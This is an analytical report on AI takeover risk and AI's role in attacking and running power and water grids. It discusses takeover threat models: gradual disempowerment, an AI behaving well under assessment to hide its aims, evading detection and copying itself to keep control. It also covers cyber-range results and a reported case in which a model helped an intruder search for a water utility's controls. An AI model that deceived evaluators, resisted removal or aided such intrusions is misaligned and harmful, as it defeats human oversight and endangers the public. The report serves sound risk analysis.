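An AI would not need to seize anything that people had already given it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how humanity could lose control without any AI planning it. Governments and companies serve people reasonably well partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does the work and fights the wars, that need fades, and people lose much of their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which have less reason to listen to their citizens than states funded by taxes.

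Each step could seem sensible to the person taking it. An employer might replace staff with an AI that is cheaper and better, and a minister might follow the advice of a system with a good record. The steps also reinforce one another, because companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence how it is regulated. Eventually, people might still vote and own shares but be unable to change much. This could count as an AI takeover because nobody would have wanted the outcome, even though people would have agreed to nearly every step.

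This route avoids most of Lee's objection. He argued that an AI would not start with control of the physical world, but Kulveit and colleagues describe why people might give it that control later. Lee partly anticipated this and advised caution about self-driving cars, humanoid robots and military drones because an AI might eventually use them to take over.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect institutions to be much better at keeping control of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that people are powerful because of their technology, which now includes AI. New technology spreads slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers.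 Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary safety methods, such as monitoring, strict limits on access and automatic cut-outs, can control an AI even if its goals are not quite right. They also doubt that AI will ever be much better than trained people at forecasting world events or persuading others to act against their own interests.

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, calls it a fallacy to assume that superior calculating ability would give a machine unlimited power. He expects the laws and institutions around each use of AI to shape what the AI can do.

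Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations would put an AI in charge of something important only after it had proved reliable in smaller roles. But an AI with hidden aims would have strong reason to behave well in those roles, as Bostrom warned. A good record is still evidence of reliability, but it is weaker evidence if the AI knows it is being assessed, and models are already getting better at recognising tests.

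The argument from institutions is much weaker against a slow takeover than against a sudden one, because Kulveit and colleagues expect the institutions that are supposed to limit AI to hand over control to it. A regulator can require a person to approve every decision, but competition may leave that person with thousands of decisions a day and no practical choice except to approve them.

### An AI needs electricity too

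Any AI that seized control would need electricity, and would therefore depend on the people who supply it. Lee points out that power, phone and internet services look automatic but need large staffs to repair them constantly. If everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop, and so would any superintelligent AI connected to it. In 2023 few if any robots could mend an overhead power line or replace a failed server, and robots also need people to repair them.

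A data centre usually has backup batteries and diesel generators, but the fuel runs out unless someone delivers more. Chips wear out too, and the factories that make new ones cost billions of dollars and depend on suppliers around the world. An AI that wanted to last would need to replace these supply chains or keep people willing to run them.

Cutting off a whole country's electricity would be one of the less sensible things for a power-seeking AI to do, because an AI running in that country might well shut itself down. A hostile army might want a blackout because it has its own electricity supply at home.

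One reply from people who expect a takeover is that the AI would wait. Bostrom's AI prepares in secret until it is strong enough, and Sable keeps some people alive while it still needs them. Needing human workers would then delay a takeover but not prevent it. The delay would still give people more time to notice and competitors more time to build AIs with other goals. Lee expected it to be decades before robots did a large share of physical work, and concluded that any takeover would be gradual enough for people to change course. People who think superintelligence would speed up robotics will expect a much shorter delay.

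The other reply is that an AI could rule people without replacing them. Dictators depend on farmers for food, but the farmers seldom overthrow them, because each farmer would have to trust the others to join in. An AI that controlled wages, news and police could keep people working in power stations in the same way. This may be the better reply because it doesn't require any new machines, but the AI would have to win over or deceive a very large number of people.

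A 2025 study from the American research institute RAND shows that extinction would be much harder to bring about than control. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon asked whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule it out, but they found it would be extremely difficult because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. They thought even a full nuclear exchange would be unlikely to kill everyone.

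"On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" concludes that to cause human extinction, an AI would need to want that outcome, control important physical systems, get human help without being found out, and be able to survive with no people left to maintain it. A takeover wouldn't require the AI to want extinction or to survive without people. The paper is therefore good evidence that extinction would not be easy to cause, but much weaker evidence against a takeover that leaves people alive and working.

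### Tests on simulated networks

Hacking is the ability on Bostrom's list that researchers have measured best. AISI tests it on cyber ranges such as "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

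Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates a power plant. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the part of the network used for ordinary computing, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking operational technology.

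That was sensible, because the result soon changed. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. AISI had estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

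Neither range had realistic defences. The networks were small and weakly protected, the models began with access to them, and nobody was actively defending them. The models were also not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company.

AISI therefore built a harder range called Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, says the range tests whether a model can find its own way through a carefully designed company network with no deliberately planted route. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes it as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, so despite its name it does not simulate a power plant. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the range took five months to design, build and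 secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that the two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy without human help in every run they completed.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
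| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". At $168 a run, money would hardly limit how many copies an attacker could use.

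Zero Energy ran automatic protection software, but it had no security team watching the network either, and no person or AI responded to the intrusion. Zorz lists other caveats from AISI's report. The models' safeguards and one of the network's usual protections were off, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A configuration error also gave the models an easier starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI noted that larger budgets or a human guide might have improved the results.

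Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, was more cautious about one of the same models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. The easier start on Zero Energy may explain some of the difference.

These abilities had not caused a visible wave of attacks by September 22. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. The NCSC still takes the test results seriously, warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

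### Getting in and staying in

The exercises on all of these ranges ended when the model reached its target, but a takeover would only be starting at that point. The owners of a real network can disconnect machines, change passwords and restore data from backups, and they usually know the equipment better than an intruder does. Lee notes that after a 2015 cyberattack cut off power to about 200,000 Ukrainians, utility workers restored it within hours by bypassing the computers.

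An AI that wanted to keep control would have to avoid discovery until it was hard to remove. The evidence on evasion is more reassuring. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though its score rose from 94% to 100% at simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% at finding and exploiting weaknesses. One comparison between two models doesn't establish a trend, but it suggests that AI can quickly get better at breaking into systems while hardly improving at going unnoticed.

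Removing an AI from one computer does not remove copies elsewhere, which gives it an important advantage over a human intruder. But an advanced model needs many expensive chips, so the more copies it runs, the more it has to deceive the people who own those chips and pay for the electricity.

If an AI gained control, it might keep it longer than any human ruler could. It wouldn't age or need an heir, and its copies might share its goals, which would remove a common cause of coups. But it's uncertain whether the copies would agree, because a few of the agents in the Hugging Face attack refused to take part while hundreds of others went ahead. Copies that receive different instructions and information may also develop different goals.

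Nobody has tested whether an AI can keep control of a computer network for months against defenders who know it is there. Tests on simulated networks with active defenders would be a start, and AISI has said it plans to build such networks. Even those tests would only cover control of one company's computers, which is much less than controlling a country.

### Three forecasts from November 2026

Christiano expects these obstacles to disappear soon. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026), he said that AI much better than humans at almost everything may exist within a year, and that people would then have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. He also thinks an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could be that capable, which would weaken the argument that it must first learn about the world by slow experiment.

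The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10. All the update's contributors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. The researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on November 27, he gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation and a much lower probability of an early intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster.

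| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover within a year | Closer to 10% than to 1% |
| Christiano | AI takeover within three years, if development continues at full speed | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Christiano | Superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown | About 1 in 3 |
| AI Futures Project | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | 35–65% |
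| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |

Only the first two rows are about takeover. Christiano also said that if developers went ahead at full speed, the risk over the next year would be significantly more than 10%. If only a superintelligence could take over, his figures imply a more than 30% chance that one built in that year would take over before the year ended. He must therefore think that an AI could get the workers and factories it lacks within months, or do without them.

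The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. That is a good reason to expect AI to become more intelligent soon, but we learn little from it about how an AI would get its power lines repaired. A reader could accept the project's dates and still agree with Lee that a takeover would take decades.

Erdil's later date is only partly reassuring. People would have more time to secure power stations and learn how to control AI, which should make a sudden takeover less likely. But they would also have more time to build capable robots and hand over the work that now makes people hard to replace.

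## How far does AI control power grids today?

In 2026 most AI in power grids gives people information or advice. A few systems act without anyone's approval, but they do narrow jobs. How much work grid operators hand over to AI matters for both risks, because an AI that only forecasts tomorrow's demand can't switch off a region, whether a hacker has taken it over or it has a goal of its own.

### Automatic control is older than AI

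For decades, machines have been able to cut off customers without human approval. If the grid's frequency falls dangerously low, relays disconnect whole districts within about a second, faster than any person could react, to save the rest of the grid. But an engineer chose the frequency that triggers each relay and can say in advance exactly what it will do.

CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, count rule-based automation like this as AI in a broad sense. By that definition, AI has helped to run grids for many years, so it is defensible but not very informative to say that AI controls the grid. The agencies' December 2025 guidance is mainly about newer systems. A machine-learning model works out its own rules from data, so engineers can test it but can't list what it will do in every situation. Language models are even harder to predict because their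 developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers.

Conventional grid automation is starting to include AI. Some modern programmable logic controllers run small learned models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state. Manufacturers also build AI into the devices they sell, for example to predict changes in the grid's frequency. A utility could therefore acquire AI without intending to.

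### Forecasts, faults and paperwork

Grid operators need to forecast how much electricity customers will use and how much the wind and sun will supply. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning as a way to make these forecasts more accurate. In South Carolina, the utility Santee Cooper has partnered with Google on AI forecasting, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. China Southern Power Grid has developed a forecasting system to support electricity trading, according to Dialogue Earth's *How far can AI improve China’s power grid?*

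Nobody has to approve a forecast, because it doesn't switch any equipment. But a wrong forecast can still do harm if operators trust it and have too few power stations ready for a cold evening. Wrong forecasts do the most harm during unexpected events such as extreme weather. According to Utility Dive, the US Department of Energy warned in 2024 that AI can be unpredictable or inaccurate when people use it to predict such events.

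AI also helps staff find faults. One storm can set off hundreds of alarms in a control room, and EPRI (2026), an American research institute for the power industry, has demonstrated a tool called aLLarMa that uses a language model to explain them. The early version online covers a single substation. In China, AI is also starting to do physical work. State Grid, which supplies more than a billion people, planned to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026 for jobs such as inspecting equipment and working on live lines, according to Li, in *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout*. An AI would need far more robots than that to replace human electricians.

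The operator also has to make sure that too many lines and power stations are not out for maintenance at once. The California Independent System Operator (ISO), which runs most of that state's grid, is testing a language-model tool for this with the software company OATI. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, say it is meant to help staff manage and coordinate planned maintenance. OATI spent several months listening to more than 200 of the operator's staff, then trained the tool on past outages, internal dictionaries and operating procedures, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. The tool handles information about outages and does not switch lines off, but it could mislead someone into approving two outages that should not coincide.

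Mistakes matter less in long-term planning because engineers have more time to catch them. The American grid operator PJM and the utility Duke Energy use AI to speed up parts of the process for connecting new power plants, according to Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster*. In July, China Southern Power Grid (2026) demonstrated an agent that wrote a full planning report for a local network in ten minutes.

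### Advice in the control room

The Dutch grid operator TenneT uses a tool called GridOptions to deal with lines that are likely to overload later in the day. It suggests remedies, such as connecting lines differently at a substation so that power takes another route, and gives the evidence for and against each. The control room operator decides whether to use them. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis written at TenneT, calls GridOptions one of the first AI tools of its kind in a control room.

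State Grid has a "virtual chief dispatcher" named Qihang in the Chinese city of Jiaxing, but its role is more limited than the title suggests. China Daily (2025) describes a human dispatcher who dealt with a tripped line with Qihang's help. The system raises alerts and prepares paperwork, and its automatic functions include making phone calls and sending work orders.

NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, found that 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States had tools for rerouting power at least partly developed and in operation, but it judged the technology to be at an early stage. Language models are further from controlling grids. Argonne National Laboratory in the United States has built GridMind, a language-model assistant that takes all its numbers from established engineering software and checks them before an operator sees them. Researchers have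 tested it on standard models of grids. *Large language model based power dispatch agent* (2026) proposes a design for an agent to plan and act in a control room, but notes that the capabilities and challenges of such agents remain unclear.

The obstacles to AI control of power grids are legal as well as technical. Gao Hongchao, who works on China's national project for virtual power plants, told Dialogue Earth that current law cannot assign responsibility for an AI's errors. He said that because of this, and because the grid puts reliability first, AI mostly helps people make decisions.

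### Where AI acts without approval

Switzerland has gone further. When supply and demand differ, the national grid operator, Swissgrid, pays power stations to raise or lower their output at short notice. An AI called the Optimizer Autopilot now predicts how much of this "control energy" the grid will need, picks the cheapest offers and activates them by itself.

At first, Swissgrid's tool only made recommendations. In Swissgrid's own account, *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, Steiner says that control-room staff were sceptical and hardly used the tool, partly because it took so much time to use. Swissgrid brought in interns to help increase its use. The company then let the tool carry out its own recommendations, and this automatic version entered service between January and May 2025. Operators keep an overview and regularly check the results.

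This resembles, on a very small scale, the gradual handover that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Nobody seized control, and asking for a person's decision had become the slow part of the process. The Optimizer can only choose among offers that suppliers have already made. A poor choice usually just costs money, though a very poor one could worsen the imbalance.

An AI agent in Xinchang, a county in eastern China, has controlled grid equipment directly. On 12 June 2026, strong sunshine produced more solar power than the local network could use, and electricity began flowing back towards the main grid. Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports that the agent instantly ordered hydropower units to stop and changed how five local lines were running, which ended the reverse flow. Xinhua does not mention anyone approving the commands.

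Xinchang's agent is the closest real system to the grid AI imagined earlier, because its makers trained it with reinforcement learning. The area's use of renewable energy has risen by about 32% in a year. If the agent were rewarded for that increase, it would have an incentive to neglect anything the reward left out, such as wear on the hydropower units. State Grid plans to use the system more widely in the province.

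Some actions on the grid have to happen too fast for a person to approve them. The US Department of Energy (DOE, 2025) describes an AI-based device from Sandia National Laboratories that can quickly cut power to sections of the grid during a fault that might start a wildfire. It does much the same job as an ordinary protective relay.

| System | What the AI does | Does a person have to approve? |
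|---|---|---|
| ERCOT, Texas | Forecasts and recommends | Yes, before operators act on a recommendation |
| California ISO (pilot) | Helps to coordinate maintenance | Yes |
| TenneT, Netherlands | Recommends ways to relieve overloads | Yes |
| Qihang, Jiaxing | Raises alerts and prepares paperwork | Yes for dispatch decisions, no for some routine messages |
| Swissgrid, Switzerland | Buys and activates control energy | No, but operators check the results |
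| State Grid, Xinchang (pilot) | Stops generators and switches local lines | Apparently not |
| Sandia's wildfire device | Cuts power to a section of the grid | No |

AI also controls customers' equipment. CCPIT's *AI helps boost energy sector's smart shift* (2026) describes a Chinese system that schedules a factory's batteries after the manager types an instruction in ordinary language. In Shenzhen, AI helped reduce peak demand more than 150 times between 2023 and 2025. Controlling equipment in factories across a city can affect the grid significantly, even though any one factory has little effect.

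None of these systems runs a national grid. Someone who took over the AI at TenneT could give operators bad advice, while in Xinchang they might control some switches. The fear that someone could turn a grid's own AI against it is therefore already realistic in a few places, but for most grids it depends on how much control operators give AI in the future.

### What changes as AI gains authority

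Staff who seldom run a system by hand get worse at it. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails, and may miss a danger because the AI missed it. Utilities would discover the loss when staff had to take over. In 2015, Ukrainian workers restored power within hours because they knew how to manage without the computers.

Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators for *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*. The operators in this small sample regarded automation as essential but worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. Utility Dive reports that a New York audit of how utilities use AI also found a risk in "growing dependency".

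Using the same model in many places could also make simultaneous failures more likely. Suppose three neighbouring control rooms each make a certain bad decision one day in a hundred, for unrelated reasons. All three will make it on the same day about once in a million days, or roughly once every 2,700 years. If all three rely on one model and face the same weather, they could all make it together one day in a hundred. Grids are built to survive the loss of any single large component, but they are much less able to withstand several failures at once.

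If thousands of batteries all use the same model to find the cheapest hour to charge, they might also start charging together and create a new peak in demand.

There is little sign yet that large grids rely on a few AI suppliers. Dialogue Earth reports that many Chinese electricity companies and research organisations are building AI tools for their own needs. Swissgrid also developed its tool in-house. But building a good model is expensive, so smaller utilities will probably buy from a few suppliers. China wants at least five specialised language models deeply embedded in its grids, power generation and other energy fields by 2027.

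Giving an AI more authority also gives attackers something new to take over or corrupt. The agencies warn that attackers could manipulate an AI's data, model or surrounding software to cause wrong decisions or get past safety measures. The data a utility gathers in one place to train an AI can also help someone plan a more precise attack. A corrupted AI can do more damage if it has more authority. If it only advises, an operator has to accept its bad advice before any harm is done. This protects the grid as long as the operator hasn't got used to agreeing with the AI.

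Some decisions about power are value judgements rather than technical ones. Zhang Shuwei, an economist at the Draworld Centre think-tank, gave Dialogue Earth the example of a grid that needs 1,000 kilowatt-hours but has only 800, so someone must choose who goes without the other 200. An AI with authority over the switches would make that choice, even if nobody had discussed how it should.

### Guidance and law

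CISA and ASD's ACSC advise caution about the step that Swissgrid took. They want utilities to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice. Where AI does have control, they recommend setting safe limits in advance and returning to ordinary automation or manual operation when the AI breaks them. They prefer that utilities send data out of the operational network to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent connection back in. They also advise utilities to consider first whether an older, simpler tool would do the job.

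All this guidance is sensible, but it is voluntary. The binding American rules come mainly from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), whose reliability standards cover the high-voltage grid. Among other things, they require certified operators in control rooms and protection for important computers, whether or not a utility uses AI. NERC has also published a non-binding white paper on machine learning in real-time operations.

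The standards also leave out most of the system. Krejsa (2025) told Congress that only 10–20% of the US electricity system is under federal cybersecurity oversight. The states are mostly responsible for local lines, the kind that the agent in Xinchang switches.

The European Union's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity. Companies that make such systems must manage the risks, keep logs, test for accuracy and security, and design the systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. The Act does not require a person to approve every action. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

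It is also unclear which grid systems the duties will reach. In the version adopted in 2024, a safety component is something that directly protects equipment or people but that the infrastructure could function without. A device that cuts the power to prevent fires seems to fit. An autopilot that balances supply and demand might not, because a grid cannot function without balancing, so a literal reading could exempt some of the systems with the most authority. (Switzerland is outside the EU, so the Optimizer escapes in any case.)

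European policy favours more AI. The European Commission's *Strategic Roadmap for Digitalisation and AI in the Energy Sector* (2026), published in June, cites former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi's report on the need to invest decisively in the technology. Curro, Andreadou and colleagues (2025) at the Commission's research centre have collected data from local grid companies on how they are putting the AI Act into practice, and where the gaps are, before the duties begin.

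### AI on the defending side

The US Department of Energy is funding both AI for power grids and protection against AI. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the department's Genesis Mission funds tools to help manage grid operations and support operators in real time. *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that department officials said in November 2026 that AI was helping them find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another. Modeling these dependencies matters because a blackout can stop water pumps and phone masts, which the people repairing the grid may need.

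In April, the department also launched the Mjölnir testbed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to study how well AI withstands attacks. ExecutiveGov's *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed* explains that utilities and technology companies can upload a model meant for grid operations and see how it performs when someone tries to mislead it. Xinchang's agent would be a good candidate for such a test.

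Another project, C2E2, uses language models to tell utility staff when and where an attack on their systems is happening. DOE's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026) says that C2E2 detects and locates threats with 95% accuracy and has cut the time needed to prepare grid data from two months to a few hours. The next phase of research will deal with hallucinations, where the model makes something up, because they could hide a real attack or cause a false alarm.

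A tool that detects attacks with 95% accuracy may still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 95% accuracy means that the tool catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless events. If 20 of 10,000 events are attacks, it will catch 19 of them and raise about 500 false alarms. Staff could still find the tool useful if they can check each alarm quickly. But it should not disconnect anything by itself, because about 96% of its disconnections would be mistakes.

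## How have people used AI against power and water systems?

Hackers caused blackouts years before AI could usefully write code, so attacks made without AI are the baseline for judging what it has added. So far, AI has saved attackers time and effort, but nobody has publicly shown that it caused a blackout or cut off a town's water.

### Attacks that needed no AI

On 23 December 2015, intruders switched off the power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They had been inside the companies' networks for months. Engineers restored the power within about six hours, largely by working the switches by hand. A second attack, on 17 December 2016, cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for roughly an hour. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included both.

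In 2015 the intruders operated the controls themselves, but in 2016 their software sent the commands. The software was automated, but it was not AI, because programmers had decided in advance what it would do, as engineers do with a protective relay. The lack of a human operator therefore does not show that an attack used AI.

On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked about 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million people. They damaged some equipment beyond repair, and grid operators lost contact with some of the farms. But the farms kept generating electricity, and no customer lost power or heat. Investigators blamed Russia, though they disagreed about which of its agencies was responsible. Poland's national computer emergency team suspected that a language model had helped write destructive software used that day against a manufacturing company,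 but the attackers used different software at the energy sites.

Water systems have a similar history. *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, from the American think tank CSIS, lists Iranian attacks going back to 2013, including an attempt in April 2020 to raise the chlorine level in Israel's water supply. In 2023 a group linked to Iran broke into a water facility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and made its machines display anti-Israel messages.

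None of these attacks did lasting harm to the public. Russia had months to prepare its cyberattacks on Ukraine's grid, but the blackouts they caused lasted only hours. It has since done far more damage to the grid with missiles and drones.

### The water utility in Monterrey

The clearest evidence of attackers using AI comes from Mexico. In late February 2026, researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material about an attack on several Mexican government organisations. Dragos, an industrial security firm that helped with the investigation, reports in *AI in the Breach* that an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for core parts of the work. One victim was a municipal water and drainage utility in Monterrey. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* dates that intrusion to January.

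The attacker got into the utility's ordinary computers but not its machinery. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, Claude identified, without being prompted, a system that was close to the water controls and might be a critical target. It then searched for a way to reach the controls but failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had compromised any operational system. The models greatly sped up the use of already public methods but invented no new way of attacking industrial equipment.

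An attacker would once have needed a specialist to identify which computer matters in an unfamiliar network. Here the model identified it, perhaps for someone who had not been looking for water controls. This supports the view that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs, though the model's help was not enough to get into the controls.

The failure is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with AI now, because it happened in January and no model completed AISI's simulated attack on a power plant until the spring.

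### The August warning

On 19 August 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), with CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agencies warned that attackers were using AI-written code, disguised as ordinary monitoring software, against programmable logic controllers (PLCs) at American sites. In its announcement, NSA (2026) lists targets that include companies that generate and distribute energy, and water, chemical and food plants.

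The advisory calls this "an active threat", but the activity was mainly reconnaissance and preparation. The agencies think the attackers were probably studying particular sites and refining their methods so they could cause disruption later. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, a summary from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, distinguishes this activity from confirmed destructive attacks. The agencies do not name a country or group.

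The advisory states as fact that AI wrote the code, but doesn't explain the basis for this claim. I see no particular reason to doubt it, since it may well rest on captured code or on intelligence that can't be published. The advisory also states that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to make such tools. That is plausible too, but it is a judgement, and the advisory doesn't measure how much time the attackers saved or how little they knew beforehand.

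### American water in July

The attacks that did disrupt services came a few weeks before the advisory. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) describes one in Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people. A water operator arrived on a Monday morning to find that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. The town asked residents to save water and used water from a tank. Workers took manual control of the pump and had the water flowing again in a couple of hours.

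Other places had similar trouble between 26 and 28 July. Maple Plain, also in Minnesota, briefly declared a state of emergency. Clayton County, outside Atlanta, briefly advised residents to boil their water after a pumping station failed overnight.

Estimates of the scale of the attacks differ because they count different things. The FBI had reports from utilities in at least seven states, and some of the attacks had degraded water operations. ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) raised the count to at least 12 states but found no widespread disruption to supplies or treatment. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) reproduces a CSIS count that lists 36 attacks in Minnesota and 9 in Michigan.

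CISA (2026) warned on 30 July of a significant increase in attacks on the water sector's controllers. In late August it said it had seen malicious activity against more than 100 systems in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). This is the largest figure, but it is a count of targets, many of which may have suffered no disruption.

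Iran is the main suspect, and the attacks came during its war with the United States. CSIS argues that the targets and methods fit Iran's earlier behaviour. One expert, speaking anonymously, told McLaughlin that intelligence linked the attacks to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. But by 12 August the US government had not officially blamed anyone, and neither Iran nor the hacker groups associated with it had claimed responsibility.

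McLaughlin reports no use of AI by the attackers. They targeted equipment whose owners had neglected basic precautions, which takes little skill. The idea that AI was involved seems to come largely from combining these attacks with the August advisory. In *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, Sabin (2026) writes that the AI-generated code was aimed at a device that had played a key role in the water attacks. Both cases involved programmable logic controllers, but the FBI had seen the July attacks only on one manufacturer's controllers, and the August advisory is about another's. The same people may have been behind both, but the AI-generated code in the August case isn't evidence that the July attacks used AI.

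### The British power plant and other cases

A small British power plant was offline for four days in July after a cyberattack, according to a Telegraph report cited in Stan's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (2026). *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) and CBS News' *Iran-linked hackers blamed for taking down U.K. power plant for first time* (2026) also report that the suspects are linked to Iran. These stories appeared within days of the Telegraph report and may largely repeat it, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

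The government's response is better evidence that something happened. Slashdot's *Iran-linked Cyberattackers Shut Down a UK Power Plant for Four Days* (2026) quotes the government telling the BBC that the country's energy system had never been at risk. The grid is built to survive the loss of a much larger plant than this one. Four days is still long compared with the blackouts in Ukraine, though a plant may stay shut while its owners check that it is safe to restart.

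Markus Mueller, of the industrial security firm Nozomi Networks, told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents. He said nobody had disclosed what kind of plant it was or which devices the hackers had reached. Any claim about AI's role is therefore a guess. Sabin's article, "AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities", uses the plant as one of its main examples but gives no evidence that the attackers used AI there.

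American energy companies may have been attacked too. In April, seven US government bodies, including the Department of Energy, published the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), and updated it in July. An EPA notice quotes an FBI official who wanted to prevent "further operational disruption and financial loss", so the campaign had evidently already done some harm. Rob Lee, who runs Dragos, told McLaughlin in August that he knew of victims outside the water sector. A state official was still worried about effects on energy and transport. These warnings and reports of unnamed victims fall far short of a record of blackouts.

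The August advisory describes the AI-written code but doesn't identify who was using it. Iran may be using AI to attack American power companies, but the April and August advisories together don't show that it is.

In late November, the Times of India reported that a cyberattack had blacked out several Israeli cities, and asked in its headline whether Iran was responsible. According to Industrial Cyber Brief's *Report claims cyberattack caused blackout across several Israeli cities* (2026), the report gave no confirmed attacker or method and did not name the grid operator. No public evidence has supported the claim so far, so I wouldn't yet count this as a cyberattack, let alone one that used AI.

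| Case in 2026 | Effect | What is known about AI's part | What is assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey water utility, January | Intrusion into ordinary computers, none found in the controls | The attacker used Claude and GPT models | That better models would have reached the controls |
| US water systems, July | Stopped pumps and brief boil-water notices | Nothing public | That AI helped the attackers to find or attack so many sites |
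| British power plant, July | One small plant offline for four days | Nothing public | That the attackers used AI at all |
| Controllers at US sites, August advisory | Mainly reconnaissance and preparation | AI wrote some of the code, according to five agencies | That the attackers could not have done it without AI |
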